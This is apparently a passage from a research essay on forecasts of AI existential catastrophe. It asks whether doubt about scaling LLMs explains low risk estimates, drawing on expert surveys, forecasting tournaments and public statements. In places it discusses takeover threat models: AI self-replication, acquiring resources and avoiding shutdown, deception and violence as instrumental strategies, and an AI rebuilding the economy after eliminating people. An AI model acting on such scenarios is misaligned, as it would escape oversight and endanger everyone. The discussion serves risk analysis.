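The concerned group's median probabilities of severe harm were 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% from 2200 to 3023, while the sceptics' were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) Much of the disagreement about severe harm in general is therefore about timing, whereas the disagreement about extinction this century is mainly about whether AI would cause it at all. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

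Sceptics replied that an AI could have many possible goals, few of which would require killing everyone, and that deception and violence have significant drawbacks for it. They regarded instrumental convergence as possible but undemonstrated. Concerned participants answered that almost any goal pursued without limit would use up resources that people need. These arguments apply whether or not AGI comes from scaling.

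#### Evidence that would change their minds

Other forecasts from the project support the same conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together, mostly questions that would be resolved by 2030. The best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting. A positive finding would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but most sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Answering even this question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from opposite groups.

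The groups also disagreed about economic growth, with the concerned group giving a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics 2%. This looks like a dispute about AGI's arrival, but it does not clearly explain the gap in risk. When participants estimated the risk assuming such growth, ten raised their estimates, eight lowered them and four made no change. Some thought such growth would prove that people could control very capable AI, and others thought it would make dangerous AI more likely.

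The project is limited as evidence about AI researchers. FRI chose people at opposite ends of the scale, most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, and nobody was selected for their view on scaling. The forecasts also date from the spring of 2023, before reasoning models and capable agents. But they show that a person can think powerful AI is almost certain and the chance of catastrophe is near zero, and still hold both views after weeks of argument.

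### Risk estimates for different arrival dates

Some forecasters have estimated the risk separately for AGI that arrives early and AGI that arrives late. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), posted on 14 September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of two online forums to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The table shows some of the answers, under each person's forum name.

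| Forecaster | Before 2025 | 2025–2029 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2059 | 2060 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Jaime Sevilla | 78% | 75% | 60% | 53% | 40% |
| Thomas Kwa | 78% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Richard Korzekwa | 59% | 39% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| Katja Grace | – | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
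| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% |

Most people in the thread thought late AGI would be less dangerous than early AGI, but the size of the difference varied. Lifland's estimate fell by less than a third from the first period to the last, Korzekwa's fell about fourfold, and the steepest falls were about sevenfold. A few people, including the forecaster who posted as sbowman, gave higher estimates for later dates.

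The differences between people are larger. For AGI that arrives in the 2030s, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk is 15 times Pope's, so the two could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

Lifland explained his own estimates in an answer posted the next day. He put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 50% and divided the other 50% into three scenarios. In the first (10%), making AI pursue the right goals turns out to be fairly easy, and extra time makes little difference. In the second (20%), hard technical work succeeds without much help from governments, and extra time lets the field grow. In the third (20%), governments and companies also slow development down. Lifland was unsure whether extra time would help in this scenario, because coordination could become harder if the leading developers were unconcerned about giving AI the right goals.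 He guessed that it would help slightly, because it would probably bring more warning signs.

He also gave the periods probabilities of 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. Weighting the table's estimates by these probabilities gives a total of 50.45%. However he changed his expected dates, the total would stay between 45% and 65% unless he also allowed for AGI never arriving. For someone with his views on danger, coming to doubt scaling would reduce the total by a few points.

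The forecasting site Metaculus turned the idea into a public question the following month. In November 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus's *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for 2030–2039, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. These estimates fall more steeply than Lifland's, and nearly all of the drop comes before 2060. Forecasters have little reason to fear being proved wrong, since nobody would be left to score their forecasts after a catastrophe, so these figures are better read as opinions than as tested predictions.

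Suppose two people accept all of the Metaculus figures. One expects scaling to work and gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2025–2029, 40% in the 2030s, 10% in 2040–2059, 5% in 2060–2099 and 5% not this century. Her catastrophe estimate is about 34%. The other doubts scaling and gives the same outcomes 5%, 15%, 25%, 25% and 30%. His estimate is about 14%. Their large disagreement about dates, together with the lower danger of late AGI, makes their estimates differ by a factor of 2.3. For his catastrophe estimate to fall to 0.1%, he would need to put the chance of AGI this century below 1%, even if he were sure that any AGI would arrive after 2060.

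#### Late arrival as an assumption and as an expectation

An estimate of the danger if AGI arrives late can differ from the estimate of someone who expects it to arrive late. One participant in the 2022 thread, who expected AGI soon, was surprised that he had given high estimates of the danger from AGI arriving after 2040, because he had often said that the world would probably be fine if people who expected AGI later were right. But when he assumed late arrival, he was partly imagining an unusual course of events, such as an AI accident in 2025 leading to a 15-year ban that ended when North Korea built AGI anyway. By then AGI would be cheaper to make and might improve faster, so the danger would be greater than after decades of ordinary slow progress.

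The same problem affects doubters in reverse. A researcher who doubts scaling and is asked how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in 2032 must imagine either that she was wrong about scaling or that someone found the missing idea very quickly. She may think the first case fairly safe, because LLMs would be familiar by then, and the second extremely dangerous. Her answer depends on which case she imagines, and a survey that asks only about the date will not record which one she chose. A better question would specify the method as well as the date, such as the risk if AGI arrived by 2035 through larger versions of present systems.

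The thread has other weaknesses. Lifland did not define AGI, and the people who answered were volunteers from forums where concern about AI is common. Comparing the same person's answers across periods avoids some of these problems, because the person's occupation, temperament and knowledge of the arguments stay the same.

### No survey measures doubt, dates and risk together

No published study appears to have asked the same people how likely current methods are to reach AGI, when they expect AGI, and how likely an AI catastrophe is, and then reported how the three answers relate.

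| Study | Doubt about current methods | Arrival dates | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI's poll (2025) | Rated | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survey of language researchers (2022) | Rated | Not asked | Rated |
| Gates's interviews (2022) | Came up in conversation | Asked | Reaction to arguments |
| Field (2025) | Rated | Only "too far away to be worth worrying about" | Rated |
| FRI's tournament (2022), in Hadshar | In written arguments | Forecast | Forecast |
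| Adversarial collaboration (2023), in Rosenberg and colleagues | In written arguments | Forecast | Forecast |
| Summit survey (2026) | Not asked | Forecast | Forecast |

The surveys that measure doubt about current methods do not include probabilities of catastrophe. Some forecasting projects do, but they record doubt only in participants' comments. Combining the two sources cannot provide the missing data, because a partial correlation requires each person's answers about doubt, AGI timing and catastrophe, or at least the three pairwise correlations from one sample.

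The missing survey would have to be larger than several of these. If the true partial correlation were −0.19, as in the invented example, the survey would need about 215 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Summit's 59 respondents and the roughly 83 people who rated Field's statements would be far too few. The survey would also have to include people who expect AGI after 2060 or never, because delay could make the most difference for these doubters.

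## Whether risk estimates moved when expected arrival dates moved

If doubt about scaling keeps catastrophe estimates low mainly by delaying AGI, the estimates should rise when researchers come to expect AGI sooner. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Over that period, the date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 19 years earlier. But their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% through the largest shift in dates, then doubled after a smaller one.

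### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. It calls machines that outperform people at every task "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared over time.

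The first two rows of the table give the year by which the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance. The other rows give the median probability of a bad outcome, with the mean in brackets where AI Impacts or the press reported it. The 2016 risk figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), those for 2022 and 2023 from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. A dash means that AI Impacts did not ask the question or the press accounts of the 2024 wave give no figure.

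| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | – |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | – | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | – |
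| The same, within 100 years | – | – | 5% (14.4%) | – |

### From 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second wave of the survey, which had 738 respondents, and the third, which had 2,778. The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between those waves, but the three median risk estimates that can be compared did not change.

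This is weaker evidence against the delay explanation than it looks, because delay predicts only a small rise here. Suppose respondents had roughly the next hundred years in mind and thought HLMI equally likely to arrive in any year until it exists. The second assumption comes close to reproducing the dates by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving. A 50% date of 2060 then implies an 84% chance of HLMI within a century of the 2022 survey, and a 50% date of 2047 implies a 94% chance within a century of the 2023 survey. If nothing else changed, the mean risk estimate should have risen by about an eighth, from 15.7% to 17.7%. If early AGI is also more dangerous, as forecasters on Metaculus think, it should have risen by nearly a quarter, to about 19%.

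The mean actually rose to 16.2%. But only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, against 1,321 in 2023, so the sampling error on the change is almost four percentage points either way. The data are consistent with no rise and with either prediction. They fit less well if respondents were thinking of the date for every occupation, which came forward 48 years. By the same method, that shift should have raised the mean to about 21%.

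The question that assumes HLMI exists is more informative, because the answers don't depend on how likely HLMI is to arrive. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, far more than chance would produce. So when researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, they did not, on average, think it more dangerous, and many seem to have thought it somewhat less dangerous.

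The answers to the two kinds of question are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 nearly every participant answered the question that assumes HLMI arrives and one of the three about extinction, which don't assume it. The mean was 9% with the assumption and 16.2% without it. Anyone who multiplied the chance of arrival by the danger should have given a lower figure without the assumption, unless they saw a large risk from weaker AI. The first question asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably leads them to give less to the worst one. The change of wording moved the mean by about seven points, more than any change from one wave to the next.

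Beliefs about what would follow HLMI barely moved either. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Respondents also read Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will deliver what people ask for rather than what they want. The share who then rated this alignment problem harder than other problems in the field rose from at most a third in 2016 to 57% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years, so it seems to be a blunt measure of how worried researchers are.

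### The hundred-year limit

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment at any time, and others how likely it was to do so within the next 100 years. No one saw both versions, so people couldn't adjust one answer to match the other. The median was 5% in both groups. The mean was 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it, a difference that could, just barely, be due to chance.

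The similar answers to the two questions don't show that timing matters little. Someone who multiplies the chance that HLMI arrives by the danger if it does would also give similar answers if they expected HLMI well within a century. With a 50% date of 2047, the limit should lower the mean only to about 15.3%. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116, 93 years after the survey. If respondents had that date in mind, the limit should have cut the mean almost in half, to about 8.5%. The result rules out only that a large part of the sample was using this later date.

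The results are also evidence against the idea that estimates are low because many researchers think AGI is very dangerous but more than a century away. Such researchers would give a low figure with the 100-year limit and a high one without it, but removing the limit raised the mean by less than two points.

The most sceptical respondents, whose estimates are near zero, may be an exception. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points without the limit and 19.9 with it. People favour round numbers, so the upper quartile was probably 20% in both groups, which would put the lower quartile at 1% without the limit and 0.1% with it. This is only a hint, because a few changed answers can shift a quartile that falls among such small numbers.

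### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. By then the 50% date for HLMI was 2042. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change, because many respondents chose one of those two numbers. In 2024, 51% of respondents to the three versions of the extinction question, pooled, gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure, and 26% gave at least 25%. The shares published for 2023 imply that between 44% and 48% gave at least 10% that year. A rise of three to seven percentage points was therefore enough to double the median. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania,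 also gives a median of 10% for the 1,489 pooled answers. The pooled mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce.

The rise is small, but larger than expected from the change in dates. Moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2042 raises the chance of HLMI within a century from 94% to 98%, which should have raised the mean answer to the general question from 16.2% to about 16.8%. Perhaps researchers revise their dates first and their risk estimates a year or two later. They may also have responded to something other than dates, such as the attention that politicians and the press gave to AI risk. Or the people who answered in 2024 may have been more worried to begin with.

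Some researchers still gave very low estimates after these changes. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the 2024 results as giving a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%. If the lower quartile was also 1% in 2023, the middle and upper estimates rose while those of the most sceptical quarter of researchers did not change. One would expect this if their scepticism had little to do with when HLMI arrives.

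Researchers gave these answers before most of the benchmark gains described earlier, and AI Impacts has not published a later wave of the survey. Anyone who doubted scaling in 2024 because models failed at long tasks has since had reason to expect AGI sooner. Surveying the same people now would be a better test than any of the four.

### Earlier dates and higher estimates by region

One comparison within the 2023 wave fits the delay explanation quite well. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. When asked to assume HLMI exists, all the regional groups gave a median of 5%. This pattern would appear if the groups agreed about how dangerous HLMI is but disagreed about when it will arrive.

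However, an 11-year difference in expected arrival dates should raise a risk estimate by roughly a tenth, which is too little to explain a doubling. The medians again fall on round numbers, so the underlying gap may be small. Respondents from different regions may also interpret "severe disempowerment" differently.

### Questions about methods and about power

Grace and colleagues report no question on whether current methods could produce HLMI, so even the 2023 wave can't directly show whether doubt about scaling goes with lower risk estimates. In the closest question, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But they gave all five inputs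 substantial weight, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. Researchers who credit past progress to algorithms may well doubt that more computing power alone will lead to AGI, but that is a guess, because the question covered only past progress.

Around 650 respondents to an AI Impacts survey rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below "even chance" (40–60%). Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals.

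Doubt that AI will seek power is a reason for a low conditional estimate, whatever the arrival date. But 2043 is four years before the 50% date for HLMI from the same wave. A respondent might expect no power-seeking from the AI of 2043 and still fear it from the AI of 2060. Asking respondents to assume that HLMI existed would have avoided this problem.

### Objections to the survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers criticised the 2023 wave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some questions tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any result could then support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions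 did not specify what AI would be able to do and when, or how it would cause extinction.

Van Erven's objection matters most for a test based on dates. The general question asks about "future AI advances" and mentions neither HLMI nor a year. One respondent may have pictured a superhuman system, and another an ordinary one in charge of nuclear weapons. The second has no reason to raise their estimate when HLMI seems closer, so a flat median could simply mean that many people were not thinking of HLMI. A question must assume that HLMI arrives to separate views on its danger from views on its arrival, although Dietterich is right that researchers who consider HLMI impossible can give only an awkward answer to such a question.

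Grace replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of other concerns. Critics had also pointed to the group's funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. She answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, she argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods, and accepted that her group's brief description of the 2022 round may have contributed.

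Any bias in the wording matters less for comparisons over time than for the estimates themselves. If the questions push everyone towards higher numbers, they do so in each wave, so the change between waves is still informative. This would not hold if the wording affected people more as AI risk became familiar.

Changes in who answers are a greater problem. In 2022 AI Impacts invited half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues and offered them $50, and 15% responded. About 10% responded in 2024, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2023, NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers as the full sample, so adding venues probably didn't cause the 13-year shift. But researchers at the leading companies now publish less at these venues, which AI Impacts thinks has left them underrepresented.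 Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, noted that the list also omits the main AI ethics conferences and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply.

People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer surveys. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little about it. A small shift in the proportions of the two groups could therefore account for a small change in the overall result.

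The dates also depend on method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that producing them involves fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgement. But the 13-year shift is too large to be due to method alone. Even the form of the question that gave later dates in 2023 put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 figure.

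Risk estimates are less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave much lower estimates when they were shown the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but if two people with the same view answered different surveys, one could still estimate 0.1% and the other 5%.

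### Following individual respondents

A median risk estimate of 5% in both 2022 and 2023 could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that half of the researchers became more worried and half less. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave of its survey, so its data cannot show individual change, but they can show whether people who expected HLMI sooner gave higher risk estimates within a wave.

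The 2023 answers are public, but no published analysis seems to relate each person's dates to their risk estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the answers to compare researchers with AI models, and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts released a new analysis of the same wave, along with its code, in December 2024.

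HLMI dates are available from 1,714 people, and if AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 800 of them also answered the general question on extinction. That is enough people to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1, much weaker than the −0.25 among the safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security. Most of the same people also estimated the outcome on the assumption that HLMI exists, so the data could separate views on when HLMI will arrive from views on how dangerous it would be. The data would not show how much of the disagreement about dates comes from doubt about scaling.

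### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

FRI, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, now surveys a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 it asked the panel for the probability of a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article gives the medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
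|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters put the risk this century at about half the experts' figure, but they do not seem to expect AGI later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reported that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The superforecasters would have to put it at about 40% for that difference alone to explain the gap in risk. In both groups, roughly 60% of the total risk falls after 2050.

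FRI also asked its forecasters to assume "rapid" progress in AI, and both groups' risk estimates roughly doubled. Because the same people answered with and without the assumption, this tests the link between speed and estimated risk more directly than comparing AI Impacts' survey waves does. According to Insider.gr, optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk would be much lower if AI developed more slowly, giving society time to adapt.

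The more likely a doubter had thought rapid progress was, the more they could lower their risk estimate by ruling it out. FRI's figure of 23% for the rapid scenario is the panelists' average prediction of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched that scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. FRI first reported the figure as the probability of that scenario, and corrected this after criticism.

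Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance and puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% overall, but at 10% if progress is rapid. Her estimate for slower scenarios must then average about 3.3%. If she became certain that scaling would disappoint and progress would be slow, her overall estimate would fall from 5% to about 3.3%.

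## Researchers who doubt scaling and the risk estimates they defend

A survey can show that a researcher doubts current methods and thinks catastrophe unlikely, but it rarely shows how she got from one opinion to the other. Some researchers have explained their reasoning in public. Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes both think LLMs will never reach AGI, and they have broadly similar expectations about what will replace them. But LeCun isn't worried at all that AI will wipe out humanity, while Byrnes thinks anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50% or less is wildly over-optimistic.

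The table gives an example of each combination of views, with the date of each statement.

| Combination | Person | On the route to AGI | On catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts LLMs, low estimate | Yann LeCun | AI needs an entirely new kind of system (October 2026) | No figure stated; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (September 2026) |
| Doubts LLMs, high estimate | Steven Byrnes | LLMs will never scale to superintelligence (June 2025) | No exact figure stated; about 50% or less is over-optimistic (June 2025) |
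| Early AGI, low estimate | Quintin Pope | Supposes AGI in 2025–2029 (2022) | 6% on that supposition (2022); around 5% overall (2023) |
| Early AGI, high estimate | Dario Amodei | AGI "could come as early as 2026" (quoted March 2025) | 10–25% (quoted September 2026) |

### LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He left Meta in November 2025 and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which he argued that the industry will eventually hit a dead end because LLMs can get only so powerful.

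According to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026, and said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those are the two fields in which scores have risen most since 2025. He also said that AI doesn't understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts the next action as people do.

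LeCun has not put a number on the risk. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes his view that any estimate is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison only places his estimate well below the chance of nuclear holocaust, so a reader who puts that chance at 10% this century will come away with a very different idea of what LeCun believes from one who puts it at 0.5%.

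Most of LeCun's reasons for confidence have nothing to do with LLMs. In Seoul he said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on the French site Developpez.com, also reports his view that intelligence does not cause a wish to dominate. Someone who expected LLMs to reach AGI next year could accept all of these arguments. Only his remark that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity depends on the weakness of present systems.

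### Byrnes and Yudkowsky

Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns and what AI built on similar principles might be like. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a post about why AI might improve suddenly ("foom"), he predicts that LLMs will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He added a note to the post in July 2026 and left that prediction in place. He uses "LLMs" to include models that handle images, the later stages of training, tools and agent software, so he doubts current approaches as a whole. He still expects AGI to come from machine learning.

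Byrnes expects AGI anyway because the human brain exists. The instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves. Yet one brain design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. So some learning algorithm can do all this, and Byrnes thinks someone will find it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

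Byrnes's conditional estimate is so high because of his doubt about LLMs. LLMs need huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate. He guesses that the next method could train a human-level system on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Tens of thousands of people could then do it. LLMs have also improved in public for years, but he expects the next method to look unimpressive until shortly before it produces superintelligence, with at most two years and perhaps 30 person-years of work in between. By his reading, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years for LLM developers.

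Byrnes doesn't argue in the post for his claim that LLMs will fall short, or defend his guess about computing power. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, which would make him unusual in his field. His estimate fits Field's survey, in which safety researchers had the most confidence in existing methods.

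Byrnes traces his view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ten or twenty years ago described a similar scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, with little computing power and no scaling. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title amounts to an estimate near 100%, conditional on someone building superintelligence, and gives no date. A reader could accept that estimate whether the superintelligence turns out to be an LLM or something nobody has invented yet.

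### Marcus

Gary Marcus has doubted LLMs for years, but his view of the risk has changed. In June 2023 he told the news agency AFP that existential threats might currently be "overblown" (*Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, The Star, 2023). In May 2025 he debated the podcast host Liron Shapira, and the programme notes for *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* put Shapira's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at about 50% and Marcus's below 1%.

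Two months later Marcus changed his mind. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he recalls that in May he had thought catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because people are genetically diverse, live all over the world and are remarkably resourceful. He had also thought AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. The danger he describes in July comes from a combination of power, recklessness, incompetence and indifference, which are mostly human failings. Reckless people can misuse a model that isn't close to AGI.

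By 10 September 2026 Marcus was again arguing against fears of extinction. The AI researcher Jacob Coxon had just told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replies that nobody needs to worry about that particular scenario. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, at least now or soon, and says superintelligence doesn't exist yet, though it presumably will eventually. He gives no new figure and addresses only extinction by 2030, so his estimate for the century could be higher than it was in May 2025.

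Marcus's main objection is that even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone who predicts doom explain this step with care. He thinks the account in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is weak. A related objection is that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, since nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. Byrnes answers that AI could wait for decades while people build more chips and robots, or, as he thinks more likely, could rebuild the economy by itself after very little preparation. Both scenarios assume a system far more capable than today's. Marcus and Byrnes both expect such a system to exist one day, but they disagree about how likely catastrophe is once it does.

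### Pope and Amodei

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, gives low risk estimates even if AGI arrives early. In the 2022 forecasting thread, he put the risk of catastrophe at 6% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029. This is close to an estimate of the risk if scaling works, because AGI that came so soon would almost certainly use methods that already existed. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope answers Yudkowsky's arguments one by one as an "alignment insider" and gives an overall estimate of around 5%.

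Whether 5% is a low estimate depends on the comparison. It equals the median estimate of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, but it is far above the median sceptic's 0.12% in FRI's adversarial collaboration.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds the view that LeCun attacks most often. Axios reports that he puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus quotes this statement as good evidence of what people at the company really think.

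### What hand-picked examples can prove

Journalists' lists of famous people's risk estimates can suggest a strong link between doubting current AI methods and giving low estimates. Of the five people Axios names, Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Amodei 10–25% and Hinton 10–20%. Only LeCun, the best-known critic of LLMs, plays down the risk. If Axios had asked Byrnes instead, the critic of LLMs would have been among the most worried people on the list.

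The table at the start of this section has the opposite problem. It lists one person for each combination of views, so its correlation between doubt and a low estimate is exactly zero, whatever the correlation is among the thousands of researchers it leaves out. Famous people are also an unrepresentative sample, because they often became famous for an unusual opinion. A doubter who gave the median answer of 5% would get less press attention. Forlini, for example, introduces LeCun as the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about AI.

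Doubt about scaling does not by itself imply a low estimate of catastrophe. Byrnes doubts scaling but rejects a low estimate. He thinks that LLMs will fall short, that another method exists, that someone will probably find it within 25 years, and that it will be hard to control. Whether or not these premises are true, they don't contradict one another. To reach a low estimate, a doubter needs at least one further premise, and the rest of this section looks at four that people have proposed.

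### "AGI is far off, so there is time to prepare"

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield in March 2025 that he "can understand" the fear of machines that nobody can control. But he thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever", and he was far more concerned about present harms such as discrimination. He gave no probability.

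In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes that general intelligence must be far off if it requires a new idea. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, nine years ago, so by this rule the next advance of that size should come in about nine years. Deep learning took off sixteen years ago, which suggests sixteen years until an advance as large as that.

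The usual formula behind the rule makes his figures easy to check. If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance that the next comes within *t* years is

P = t / (a + t)

For *a* = 9, P reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine, matching Alexander's numbers. Over the 74 years to 2100, it gives an 89% chance of another advance on the scale of the transformer and an 82% chance of one on the scale of deep learning. The chance of an advance as large as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s is still about one half. If a doubter accepted this and thought such an advance would be enough for AGI, she would lower her estimate of catastrophe this century by at most half, assuming the same danger once AGI exists.

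The rule is crude, though, because it ignores everything about the problem except the time since the last success. An advance as large as deep learning might also not be enough, as doubters think happened with LLMs, and a researcher who thinks AGI needs several such advances in a row can defend a much later date. Alexander sees his figures as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. He also expects companies to try the alternatives they already have as soon as LLMs stop improving, and to lose only a few months, which seems too quick. Byrnes, who would like the search to fail, points out that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's algorithm without success.

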